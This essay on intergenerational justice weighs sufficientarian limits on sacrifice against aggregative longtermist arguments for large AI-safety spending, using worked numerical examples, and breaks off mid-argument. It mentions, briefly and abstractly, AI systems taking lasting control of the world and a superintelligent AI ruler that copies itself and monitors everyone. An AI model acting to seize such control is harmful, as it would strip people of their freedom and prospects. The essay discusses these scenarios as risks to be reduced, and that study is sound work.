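# Sufficientarian limits on duties to future generations and the justified cost of AI risk reduction

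## The question and the ideas it rests on

A society that wants to lower the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence can pay for safety work, such as research into controlling AI systems and testing them before release, or it can slow the development of more powerful systems. Either way, people alive now give something up. How much they should give up is a question for moral philosophy as well as policy, because much of the benefit may go to people who do not exist yet, and philosophers disagree about what the living owe them.

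Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the two options safety progress, which is the ability to develop each new level of AI capability safely, and capability restraint, which is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Restraint now has prominent supporters inside the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Even a society that could choose freely would still need to know how much cost is justified.

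Philosophers have approached this question in three ways. Sufficientarians hold that justice requires people to have enough, which seems to limit what the living must sacrifice for their descendants. Aggregative longtermists argue that very large investments in safety are worth making because an enormous number of people may live in the future. Others count only what safety is worth to people alive today.

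### Welfare, enough and adding up

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A distribution is a pattern of who has how much of something, such as welfare or money, and theories of distributive justice are accounts of which distributions are just. Egalitarians focus on the gaps between people, while prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Shields (2020) explains in *Sufficientarianism* that, for sufficientarians, a central question about any society is whether its members have secured enough of some goods.

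Sufficientarians have to specify what people should have enough of. Money is a poor measure, since two people with the same income can lead very different lives if one of them is seriously ill. Heikkinen (2025), in *Why intergenerational sufficientarianism is not enough*, lists welfare, capabilities (real opportunities to do or be something, such as to be well nourished) and the satisfaction of needs as possible measures. Meyer and Pölzler, in *Basic Needs and Sufficiency*, choose basic needs, among them drinkable water, food and health care. Needs have an advantage as a measure for people who will live far in the future. Nobody can say what people will want in three centuries, but a person without food will suffer organ damage and eventually die in any century, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* makes in favour of this measure.

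The sufficiency threshold is the level at which a person has enough. Some authors set it near subsistence, others as high as contentment with one's life. Intergenerational sufficientarianism applies this idea across time and holds that, as a matter of justice, present people owe future people enough. *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation* (Timmer 2024) describes the core of the view as the claim that people should be free from deprivation no matter when or where they are born. Some versions add that justice requires nothing beyond enough, while others allow weaker claims of justice above the threshold.

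To aggregate is to add up benefits and losses across people and compare the totals. Suppose that a public fund can either save one person's life or cure a mild headache in each of a very large number of people. On an aggregative view, enough headaches would outweigh the life. Many people find that absurd, yet the same people usually aggregate without hesitation when the choice is between saving one life and saving five. Decisions about AI risk raise the issue on a far larger scale, because the total might include the interests of everyone who may ever live.

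*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism as, roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism goes further. It holds that in the most important decisions, the best option is among those that are best for the far future, and so is the option we ought to take. Thornley's *Summary* of the main paper defending the view separates these two claims, the first about the value of actions and the second about duty. A person could accept the first while denying that anyone must always do what is best. Longtermists can also give weight to people alive today. *Longtermism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explicitly rejects the idea that future interests matter to the total exclusion of the present generation.

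The remaining term, existential catastrophe, is harder to define. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries to work out exactly which events count as existential catastrophes. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction counts. It would not be a disaster if humanity's descendants evolved into another species and went on living good lives, so the definition excludes that case. It includes losses other than extinction because a totalitarian regime with advanced technology might take permanent control of the world and keep most future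 people in wretched conditions.

### Three losses

So broad a term covers outcomes that are bad for quite different reasons. An AI catastrophe could bring any of three losses:

1. People alive now die.
2. People in the future live badly, for instance because a regime or an AI system has taken lasting control of their world.
3. People who would have lived in the future never exist.

These losses do not always occur together. Sudden extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, but there would be no future people to live badly. A government that used AI to entrench itself permanently might kill relatively few people and leave the population as large as ever, while condemning most future people to miserable lives. Greaves also describes a war or pandemic after which a remnant of humanity survives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. If an AI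 system caused a collapse like that, it would bring all three losses.

Greaves points out that if intelligent, sentient AI systems replaced humanity as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. But a violent replacement would still kill everyone now living. Someone who cares only about the total amount of welfare in the universe would judge that event very differently from someone who cares about the people already here.

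Disagreement is sharpest over people who never exist. People who judge outcomes by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives consider premature extinction enormously bad because it prevents so many good lives. The verdict is much less clear on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. People who care far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness may doubt that premature extinction would be bad at all. Permanent tyranny divides opinion less. Greaves expects that even people who see nothing terrible in extinction would consider a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover a catastrophe.

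The three positions on AI spending weigh the losses differently. Aggregative longtermists give most weight to the people who would never exist, though they also worry about a permanently bad future. Sufficientarians have their strongest case when future lives would be bad, because a person living below the threshold has exactly the complaint that counts in their theory. The argument from the interests of people alive now rests on deaths among those people.

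### Three costs

Reducing the risk also has different kinds of costs, the simplest of which is money. A government that spends money on safety research cannot spend it on hospitals. In *Longtermism and its Limits*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Jordan Walters argues that the funds have to come from somewhere, and that a strict longtermist may struggle to justify even what people spend on funerals and memorials.

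AI may bring large benefits, and slowing its development would postpone them. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might prevent many such deaths. If so, people who could have been saved would die during each month of delay. But waiting can also give researchers time to make the technology safer, so that more people live to see the benefits. Bostrom's models weigh these two effects against each other, counting only the interests of existing people. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom declined to endorse that restriction as the whole of ethics, but defended it as one component that a fuller view might include.

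To a sufficientarian, a tax on yachts and a cut in vaccination programmes are very different policies even if they provide the same amount for AI safety, because the cut burdens people who already lack enough. As Timmer states the view, actions that bring prosperity to future generations but cause deprivation in this one are unjust. Delaying AI can also burden people who lack enough. If AI would have produced a cheap malaria drug, a child in a malarial region may die because of a year's delay that hardly affects a healthy person in Geneva.

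None of these is a net cost, because a catastrophe could come within the lifetimes of the people who pay to prevent it, and their spending would then give them some protection too. 80,000 Hours stresses this in reply to the charge that longtermists neglect the present.

### The non-identity problem

Strangers in distant countries already exist, but which future people will exist depends on what the living do. This causes problems for almost any account of what the living owe them. If a child's parents had conceived a month later, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. Large policies change when many children are conceived. The European Commission has found that Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme, may have produced more than a million babies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this figure to illustrate the point, since most of those children would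 very likely never have existed if neither parent had gone abroad.

*The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells an example from Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did much to make the problem famous. A community decides to use up its natural resources instead of conserving them. For two centuries life is slightly better than it would have been, and after that it is much worse. A person living in the bad period has a life that is hard but worth living. If the community had conserved its resources, people would have met different partners and had children at different times, and this person would almost certainly never have existed. So the policy has not made this person, or anyone else alive at that time, worse off than they would otherwise have been. It looks as though the community has harmed nobody in the distant future, but it surely had some moral reason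 to choose differently.

Racing ahead with AI, or slowing it down for ten years, would likewise change who is born. People who one day live under an AI-enabled tyranny could not say that a slowdown would have given them better lives, because other people would have been born and had those better lives instead.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the difficulty to three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for someone. The second is that giving a person a flawed life that is still worth having does not make things worse for them if they could have had no other. The third is that some acts that do this are wrong. A few philosophers reject the third claim and accept that such acts are permissible, at least in some cases. More commonly, they reject the first and judge outcomes impersonally, for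 instance by total welfare, regardless of who enjoys it. This explains why the community should have conserved its resources, but it also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large population with excellent lives can be worse than a sufficiently vast one whose members have lives barely worth living.

Another response is to revise the idea of harm. On the threshold conception, bringing a person into existence below a certain level can harm them, even if no better life was open to them. The comparison is with how well off they ought to be, so it does not matter that they would otherwise not have existed. Meyer and Roser (2009), in *Enough for the Future*, base their case for intergenerational sufficientarianism on this idea. They first use a threshold to answer the non-identity problem, then argue that the threshold should be sufficientarian.

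Taken alone, the threshold conception misses some obvious harms. A thief who steals a millionaire's convertible harms the owner without pushing them below any plausible threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers a combined notion, on which an act can harm someone either by making them worse off than they would have been or by leaving them below the threshold. This notion covers the theft, as well as people born into an AI-enabled tyranny if their lives fall below the threshold. It does not cover people who never exist, because they have no level of welfare to compare.

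### Justice and benevolence

If people who never exist cannot be harmed, any reason to bring them into existence must be something other than preventing harm to them. A duty of justice is owed to someone. If Anna lends Ben money, Ben owes it to her to pay it back, and she has a complaint if he does not. A reason of benevolence is a reason to do good even where nobody can claim the benefit as their due. Ben may have an excellent reason to give to charity, but if he picks one good cause over another, the people the second would have helped cannot usually say that he has taken what was theirs. Reasons of benevolence can still be weighty, and a great deal of good may be at stake.

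Philosophers disagree about whether future people can have claims of justice against the living. Under the will theory of rights, a person has a right only if they can exercise it, by demanding that others respect it or by waiving it. People born three hundred years from now can do neither to anyone alive today. Under the interest theory, a right need only protect some interest of the person who holds it. Defenders of intergenerational justice need something like the interest theory, together with the observation that future people will have interests that present actions can damage.

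According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no right to be brought into existence. Prospective parents may owe it to a child not to create them in a terrible condition, but they do not owe it to a merely possible child to create them. Anyone who thinks it matters whether humanity continues must therefore look for a reason other than the rights of future people. One possible reason is benevolence, or the impersonal value of good lives. Another is a duty to people of the past and present. The living inherited valuable things from their predecessors, and many of their contemporaries devote themselves to projects that make sense only if there are people later on, so destroying the conditions these depend on would show a lack of respect. Future people would benefit from this duty, but the living would not owe it to them.

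A sufficientarian ceiling on sacrifice could limit what justice requires without limiting what there is reason to do. Suppose justice requires only that future people have enough, and a government has done everything it can to ensure this. It wrongs no future person by stopping there, but it may still have strong reasons to spend more on AI safety. Political philosophers also dispute whether it may tax people for the sake of benevolence alone when some of them would rather keep the money.

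## The sufficientarian case: future people are owed enough

Sufficientarianism took its modern form as an attack on equality. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource, say food or medicine, to stay alive, when there are only forty units. If they share equally, each gets four units and everyone dies, but if eight people get five units each, those eight live. Equality is a terrible aim here, and it seems much better to make sure as many people as possible have enough.

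The example depends on four units being useless. If a person could instead survive on four units, though hungry and often ill, letting two people die so that the other eight can be comfortable would seem less sensible. Frankfurt's case is good evidence that equality can be the wrong aim under severe scarcity, but much weaker evidence that the number of people above some line is what matters in general. Frankfurt also used the example against the economists' claim that each further unit of a good benefits its owner less than the one before.

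Frankfurt wrote mainly about money and set the standard fairly high. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) recounts that, for Frankfurt, a person has enough money if they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more. If nobody fell short of that, Frankfurt thought, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, a later defence of the view, notes that Frankfurt mainly aimed to criticise and that the positive case remained incomplete.

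Roger Crisp supplied more of a theory in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) by asking what an impartial and compassionate spectator would care about. The spectator would want to help people who are badly off, and would care more the worse off they are, the more of them there are and the more they would benefit. But compassion stops at some point. It seems silly to insist that the rich of Beverly Hills should receive some fine wine before the super-rich do because they have less. Crisp puts the threshold where compassion stops, and gives absolute priority to benefits to people below it unless those benefits are trivial. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, calls this a very attractive version of the doctrine. Still, compassion is only one reason to care about who gets what. A person might feel no pity for either group in Beverly Hills and still think it unfair to tax the rich more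 heavily than the super-rich.

### The positive and negative theses

Paula Casal introduced the debate's standard terms in a 2007 article, *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough*. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that once people are above the threshold, other distributive requirements, such as reducing inequality or favouring the worse off, do not apply. Casal (2024) observes in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* that few authors reject the positive thesis altogether. The dispute is over the negative thesis, which could limit what the living owe, because a duty to ensure that people have enough ends when they have it, unlike a duty to make people better off.

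This stopping point looks most natural if "enough" means enough to meet people's needs. Casal points out that once a starving stranger has eaten enough, no further nutritional benefit is possible. There may be other reasons to help the stranger, but hunger is no longer one of them. Welfare and income have no such built-in stopping point, so a threshold on either is more likely to look arbitrary.

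Many sufficientarians now defend a weaker claim than the negative thesis. In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), Liam Shields proposes that people have weighty reasons to secure enough, and that once they have done so, their reasons to secure further benefits change (the shift thesis). In the more precise version quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the weight of reasons to benefit a person changes with how well off the person is, and the rate of that change itself changes abruptly at the threshold. On a graph, the line has a kink at that point, which is why some philosophers call one version of the view "kinky" prioritarianism. Claims of equality or priority can still apply above the threshold, but with less force.

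Meyer and Roser draw a different distinction, between weak and strong sufficientarianism. The weak version gives extra weight to benefits to people below the threshold, but this extra weight shrinks as they approach the threshold and reaches zero there. A large enough benefit to people above the threshold can still outweigh a small benefit to someone below it. The strong version gives people below the threshold lexical priority, so no benefit to people above it, regardless of its size or how many people receive it, can outweigh any benefit to people below. Meyer and Roser adopt the strong version for relations between generations.

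### Counting people or adding up shortfalls

Sufficientarians also need a rule for cases in which some people will fall short whatever anyone does. Frankfurt's example suggests the headcount rule, which maximises the number of people who have enough. Page (2007), in *Justice Between Generations*, applies it across time, so that as many people as possible should have enough well-being for a decent life, regardless of when they live. A variant maximises the share of people who have enough. The main alternative is the shortfall rule, which minimises the total amount by which people fall below the threshold.

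Suppose the threshold is 50 units of welfare, a person at exactly 50 has enough, and a society of 1,000 people must choose among three outcomes.

| Outcome | Distribution | People with enough | Total shortfall | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 people at 49, 900 at 200 | 900 | 100 | 184,900 |
| Q | 1,000 people at 60 | 1,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| R | 10 people at 0, 990 at 60 | 990 | 500 | 59,400 |

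R is better than P by the headcount rule, because 90 more people have enough. P is better than R by the shortfall rule, because 100 people who are each one unit short have a total shortfall of 100 units, while ten people who are each 50 units short have a total of 500. Q is best by both rules, since nobody in it falls short. Anyone who only adds up welfare will choose P, which contains about three times as much as Q or R.

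Ranking R above P seems harsh, because it leaves ten people with nothing so that a hundred others, each one unit short, can reach the threshold. Under the headcount rule, a doctor should also move one patient from 49 to 50 rather than another from 0 to 49. Timmer describes an odder consequence. If a dying patient cannot reach the threshold, some versions would favour benefiting someone well above it over giving the patient another minute of life.

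The shortfall rule does better here, but it treats every missing unit alike. Ten people at 0 have a total shortfall of 500, and 600 people at 49 have a total shortfall of 600, so the rule requires helping the 600 and leaving the ten with nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the usual rules of both kinds will often sacrifice the worst off to help people who are badly off, but less so. One remedy it describes is to use the priority view below the threshold, so that a unit counts for more the worse off its recipient is.

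One simple way to do this is to square each person's shortfall before adding. The ten people at 0 then score 25,000 and the 600 people at 49 score 600, which reverses the verdict. More than 25,000 people at 49 would still outweigh the ten.

### Why a threshold for future people

Meyer and Roser defend sufficiency specifically for relations between generations, which they argue are special. Among people who live at the same time, they regard the priority view as a plausible candidate. Their argument begins with the threshold conception of harm, their answer to the non-identity problem. If future people's complaint is that they fall below a level to which they were entitled, a theory of justice for them needs a threshold, and the remaining question is what kind.

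Meyer and Roser arrive at an absolute standard of enough largely by elimination, since it avoids the problems with three alternatives. If the threshold were the average well-being of a person's own contemporaries, the living would do no wrong by leaving everyone in the future equally miserable. If it were the level the living themselves enjoy, a desperately poor generation would have no duty to save so that its successors could escape poverty. Meyer and Roser also reject entitling future people to whatever the priority view would give them, because they think this would demand far too much of the living.

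This is a decent argument for including an absolute standard, but it does not show that justice requires nothing more. Meyer and Roser allow that comparisons with other people may help to set the threshold, and object only to setting it by comparisons alone or by priority alone.

They add an argument from our ignorance of the future. How well off people are depends on which careers, relationships and ways of life are open to them and on what their society values. People today cannot predict these for remote generations, because they depend on technologies not yet invented and on choices that future people will make. So nobody can say who in 2400 will be better off than whom. Basic needs are much easier to predict. There is also less reason to worry about inequality between people who never meet. One common objection to large gaps in wealth is that the rich use their money to dominate the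 poor, but a rich person in 2400 cannot dominate a poor person today.

*Basic Needs and Sufficiency* builds on this by adding a duty to enable future generations to meet their needs. The living cannot feed people who will be born in three centuries, but they can leave them soil, knowledge and working institutions. Because the living cannot guarantee the result, Schuppert (2025), in *Satisfying Future People's Basic Needs*, argues that they should make it extremely likely that future people will be able to meet their basic needs. Developing AI that carries a small chance of lasting tyranny can breach this duty even if the most likely future is a rich one.

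A threshold also leaves future people without a complaint in some cases where one might expect them to have one. Meyer and Roser discuss a woman with an illness who will have a child with a slight handicap if she conceives now, or a different, healthy child if she first takes a three-month treatment. The first child would still have a life above the threshold, so she does not owe it to that child to wait, though she may have other reasons to wait. Unruh raises the same issue for whole societies, with a case in which everyone will be very well off under one policy and only moderately well off under another, but above the threshold under both. Neither policy harms anyone in the threshold sense, so that notion of harm cannot explain why the first is the better choice. The philosopher Axel Gosseries, whose work Unruh is discussing, responds by separating duties of justice from duties not to harm.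 A sufficientarian who wants a limit on sacrifice may prefer to accept that future people have no complaint in such cases. On this view, if slower AI development left later generations comfortable but much less rich than they might have been, the living would have wronged none of them.

### Where the limit on sacrifice comes from

Part of the limit comes from the negative thesis, which implies that the living have no duty of justice to make future people richer if those people will have enough anyway. How much this reduces the duties of the living depends on how well off one expects future people to be. Page notes that enthusiasts for economic growth, such as Wilfrid Beckerman and Bjørn Lomborg, think almost everyone in future generations will be better off than their predecessors, despite inherited environmental problems. If that is right, most of the duty will be met without deliberate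 effort, leaving only the duty to guard against events that would push people below the threshold.

The other part comes from applying the same threshold to everyone. People alive now are also entitled to enough, and Meyer and Roser call a claim against present people unreasonable if meeting it would push them below the threshold to give future people trivial gains.

Under the priority view, such claims could easily succeed. Casal considers a future with more than a billion people for every person now alive, in which the living are "outvoted" even if each future person's interests get less weight. Suppose one living person drops from 60 to 10 and, as a result, a billion future people, all already at 200, each gain a millionth of a unit. The loss is 50 units and the total gain is 1,000. A prioritarian can refuse this trade only by counting the living person's units more than twenty times as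 heavily as the future people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the priority view avoids this kind of implication if future people will be better off than the living whatever happens. That seems too optimistic, because the result depends on how steeply the weights fall, and with enough future people their total gain will outweigh the loss at any fixed ratio of weights.

A strong sufficientarian rejects the trade because benefits to people above the threshold cannot outweigh a loss below it. A weak sufficientarian may have to accept it. Meyer and Roser admit in a footnote that weak sufficientarianism can produce the same excessive demands as the priority view, since benefits to very many well-off people may still add up to more than the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls the weak version more plausible between generations, citing later work by Meyer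 and Harald Stelzer, but that version does not reliably prevent benefits to many well-off future people from outweighing losses to the living.

Even the strong version does not rule out a trade in which living people fall from 200 to 60 and a billion future people rise from 200 to 201, because everyone stays above the threshold. Under Meyer and Roser's formula, benefiting people above the threshold matters more the more of them there are. The living can refuse this trade as a matter of justice only because future people at 200 have no claim to more. The limit therefore needs an account of what people are entitled to, as well as a ranking of outcomes.

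The limit also doesn't protect luxuries when future people lack necessities. Casal quotes the ecological economist Herman Daly, who ranked the basic needs of the present first, the basic needs of the future second, and the extravagant luxury of the present third. On that ordering, a rich country could owe a great deal to future people who would otherwise fall below the threshold. How much lexical priority for these people might require is a separate question.

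### Saving and using up

Economists and philosophers often state duties to the future in terms of saving. A generation saves if it passes on more than it inherited, and dissaves if it passes on less. *The Theories of Justice Between Generations*, a survey by Gosseries, classifies theories by whether they forbid, permit or require each. In *Intergenerational Justice, Sufficiency and Health*, Gosseries (2016) finds that sufficientarianism permits both, with qualifications.

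Suppose the next generation needs capital worth 70 to have enough. A generation that inherited 100 may pass on 130, or it may pass on 70 and spend the other 30 on itself. A generation that inherited 50 has to save 20, provided it can do so and still have enough. A generation's duty depends mainly on what its successors need, and much less on what it inherited. Many people will find the permission to spend the 30 too generous. The same rule could let a generation run down most of its inheritance simply because it wants to, as long as the next one has enough.

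John Rawls took a stricter position. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, his threshold is the set of conditions needed to establish and preserve just institutions. A society must save while it is still building these institutions. Once they are secure, justice requires only that it maintain them. But Rawls also thought that people at this later stage should leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received, which removes most of their permission to draw down what they inherited. Sufficiency can hardly justify this further requirement, and the encyclopedia suggests that egalitarian considerations could support it.

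Other authors restrict the permission according to what a generation uses up. Vasconcellos Oliveira's *Irreplaceable Goods* (2022) connects sufficiency with sustainability through goods that nothing else can replace. Casal goes further. She describes a view she calls Conservative Sufficiency, on which people may transform natural resources as they like if everyone, present and future, will have enough. She prefers Conservationist Sufficiency, on which meeting human needs is the best excuse for damaging the environment, and people lose that excuse once everyone has enough. Both views accept the positive thesis, but they reach opposite conclusions about what a rich society may do after that.

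### How much is enough?

This depends on where the threshold lies, and sufficientarians put it in very different places. Schuppert distinguishes three conceptions of basic needs. On the minimal conception, people need only what keeps them alive, so a minimalist would accept future generations living on highly nutritious porridge if the supply were guaranteed to last forever. On the moderate conception, people need what protects them from serious and sustained harm, which includes health, education, social ties and some autonomy. On the thick conception, they need everything a flourishing life requires, perhaps even a smartphone or a fulfilling love life.

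Schuppert rejects the minimal conception as too thin for a theory of justice. The thick conception includes too much, since an unfulfilled love life does not create the kind of emergency that a lack of water does. Schuppert settles on the moderate conception but makes it more demanding than it sounds. People in different cultures meet the same need in different ways, and it would be disrespectful for the living to decide in advance how future people must meet theirs. So the living have to preserve a range of ways to satisfy each need. Schuppert calls the resulting view "quasi-sufficientarian".

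Thresholds based on welfare can be much higher, and Timmer collects several. Robert Huseby once set the threshold at a level of welfare with which a person is content, and Ingrid Robeyns has proposed setting it at a fully flourishing life. Yitzhak Benbaji describes a luxury threshold, above which any small benefit would be something like another holiday or better wine. Billions of people alive today fall short of the eighty years of high-quality life that Crisp suggested would be enough for anyone, and probably more than enough.

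Small differences can matter as well. Page compares three environmental policies by their effects on two generations that do not overlap:

| Policy | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate conservation | 49 | 46 |
| No conservation | 55 | 45 |
| Radical conservation | 40 | 40 |

Page uses the numbers to compare equality, priority and utilitarianism, but they also show how much sufficientarian rankings depend on the threshold. If the generations are equal in size and the threshold is 50, the headcount rule favours no conservation, the only policy under which anyone has enough. At 46, it favours moderate conservation, under which everyone has enough. At 40, it ranks all three policies equally. The shortfall rule is a little less sensitive. It ranks moderate conservation and no conservation equally at 50, and favours moderate conservation at 46. No sufficientarian can claim to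 measure the welfare of a distant generation to within four points in fifty, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive a precise budget from the theory.

### Casal's objections

Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports Casal's 2007 argument that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them. The best-known objection, as Nielsen (2017) describes it, is that above some threshold, the inequality between the super-rich and people who barely have enough would be no concern of justice. Suppose that a government has to raise money for AI safety, and that every citizen will have enough whatever it does. It could tax billionaires, or it could raise the same total from people just above the threshold. The negative thesis gives no reason to prefer taxing the billionaires, which is hard to believe.

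With a low threshold, sufficientarians seem to care too little about people just above it. A higher threshold would help, because people who barely had enough would then be comfortable, but it makes the priority for people below the threshold harder to defend. If enough means contentment, a person who is nearly content gets absolute priority over a very large number of people who are a little more than content.

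Absolute priority causes trouble wherever the threshold is set. In the earlier example, moving from P to Q gives 100 people 11 units each and takes 140 units from each of 900 others, for a total of 1,100 units gained and 126,000 lost. The strong version requires approving this move, even though a single unit would have lifted each of the 100 to the threshold. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, raises an objection of this sort and calls it excessiveness. Knight finds more promise in versions without lexical priority, but their defenders then have to specify how much priority they want instead.

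Sufficientarians can answer the charge of indifference with the shift thesis, which allows weaker claims of equality or priority above the threshold. *Why not More Equality?* also distinguishes being indifferent to the inequalities that remain when everyone has enough from being agnostic about them. An agnostic sufficientarian can rely on another principle to justify making billionaires pay the tax. Timmer's earlier article replies to the charge that sufficientarians make a fetish of thresholds. Rawls also gives some benefits priority over others, placing basic liberties ahead of economic resources, and few critics reject all such priorities on principle. Sufficientarians are therefore not unusual in giving some benefits priority, but this doesn't tell them where to set the threshold.

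The most important reply here is that the objections concern contemporaries. Casal herself thinks that combining the positive and negative theses faces decisive objections within a generation, but she grants that the combination remains prominent between generations, where its rivals also struggle. Heikkinen (2026), in *Equality and the Future*, gives an example. If inequality is bad in itself, and future people will be better off than the living, then their existence makes human history more unequal. This seems to count against creating them, which is at least as strange as anything that follows from the negative thesis.

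However, the reply is incomplete because people in the same future generation will be one another's contemporaries, as are the people who must share the cost of AI safety today. If sufficiency is the wrong principle for dividing a tax bill, it is still wrong when the tax pays to protect future people.

### Choosing a version

Heikkinen (2025) challenges sufficientarianism more systematically. Sufficientarians say their view solves the non-identity problem and avoids the repugnant conclusion, among other advantages. Heikkinen formulates several precise versions of the view and argues that none has all these advantages and that every plausible version faces serious further problems.

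The rules already introduced illustrate the difficulty. Maximising the number of people who have enough leads to a milder version of the repugnant conclusion, in which numbers outweigh the quality of lives. By that rule, a population of 2,000 people at 51 is better than one of 1,000 people at 200, although the lives in the larger population, while decent, are only just above the threshold. Maximising the share of people with enough avoids this result, but it makes the two populations equally good, which is not obviously right either. Under the shortfall rule they are also equally good, and so is a world with no people.

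The same thing happens with the demands on the living. Lexical priority stops people who already have enough from outweighing the living, but it requires the move from P to Q. Weighted priority can avoid that move, but then large numbers of well-off future people can outweigh the living. A threshold notion of harm solves the non-identity problem for people who fall below the threshold, but not when two possible futures are both above it.

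A defender of sufficiency can also accept other duties to future people. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, treats leaving them enough as one of two duties, the other being to leave them a fair share. The second duty answers the worry that sufficiency requires too little, but it also raises what the living owe and so weakens the limit on sacrifice.

In a later article, Timmer tries to keep some of the protection by using two thresholds, one for deprivation and a higher one for affluence. Preventing deprivation in one generation always outweighs providing affluence in another, but every other case requires weighing the competing benefits. Suppose the affluence threshold is 150, the 900 people at 200 are alive now, and the 100 people at 49 will live later. The living would have to give up what they have above 150 if that were the only way to lift the others to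 50. The theory leaves open how to judge whether they must give up more.

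## The aggregative longtermist case for large investment

Timmer's theory leaves open how much the living must give up once everyone has enough. Aggregative longtermists answer this by choosing the option with the highest expected total welfare, which can justify spending far more on AI safety than a duty to leave people enough seems to require.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), also the first essay in Greaves and colleagues' 2025 collection, gives the best-known version of the argument. Greaves and MacAskill ask how a society should spend money that it may use for any cause. They compare the options with malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They doubt that any well-tested way of helping people soon does much better. Strong longtermism is true of this decision if some other use of $100 does far more good, with most of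 that good coming more than a century from now.

### The number of future people

The argument starts from the expected number of future people, an average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives per century. That makes a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) future lives, more than 10,000 for each person now alive.

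Their other scenarios contain far more lives. There could be 10²⁷ if people settle the Solar System and 10³⁶ if they settle the Milky Way, or 10⁴⁵ if the Milky Way scenario includes conscious digital beings. Such futures may be unlikely, but they account for most of the expected number of lives. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves that number, while a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² to it. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. For readers who distrust such speculation, they repeat the argument with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, their figure for a future confined to Earth.

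They ask sceptics to imagine learning that civilisation had spread across many solar systems, and to consider whether this would surprise them as much as winning the lottery. That is a good reason not to treat space settlement as impossible, but a poor guide to whether its probability is one in a hundred or one in a million. The expected number of people is ten thousand times larger at the higher probability.

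The argument also requires that people count equally whenever they live. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that an event matters just as much in ten thousand years as it would today. Many economists instead discount future welfare by a fixed percentage each year. Mogensen calculates in *Moral demands and the far future* that, at a rate of just 1%, sparing one living person a one-in-a-million risk of death would be worth about as much as preventing 4 × 10¹⁵ deaths 5,000 years from now. Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument fails if even a modest discount of this kind is correct, but almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting.

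With equal weight and a vast future, tiny changes in risk become very valuable. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism*, Greaves gave 10¹⁵ as a plausible average for the number of future people. Suppose a safety project lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion. The expected gain is

10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁶,

or a million lives. The project will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Still, anyone who goes by expected totals must treat it as equal to saving a million people for certain, which would cost $4 billion with bed nets.

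### What $100 buys

The large number of possible future people supports large investment only if someone can predictably change the far future. Most effects of most actions fade or become impossible to foresee, and Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds two models to test whether this unpredictability cancels out the future's importance. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in "persistent states", which tend to last extremely long once the world enters them. Extinction is the obvious example, and rule by a superintelligent AI may be another, because such a ruler could copy itself, monitor everyone and never die. An action that makes a better persistent state more likely has expected effects that do not fade.

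Greaves and MacAskill have no hard data for AI, so they rely on judgement. They assume a probability of at least 0.1% that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, although expert estimates tended to fall between 1% and 10%. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of this risk. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and that $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. The table gives their estimates of the expected lives saved per $100, compared with 0.025 for bed nets.

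| Expected future people | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

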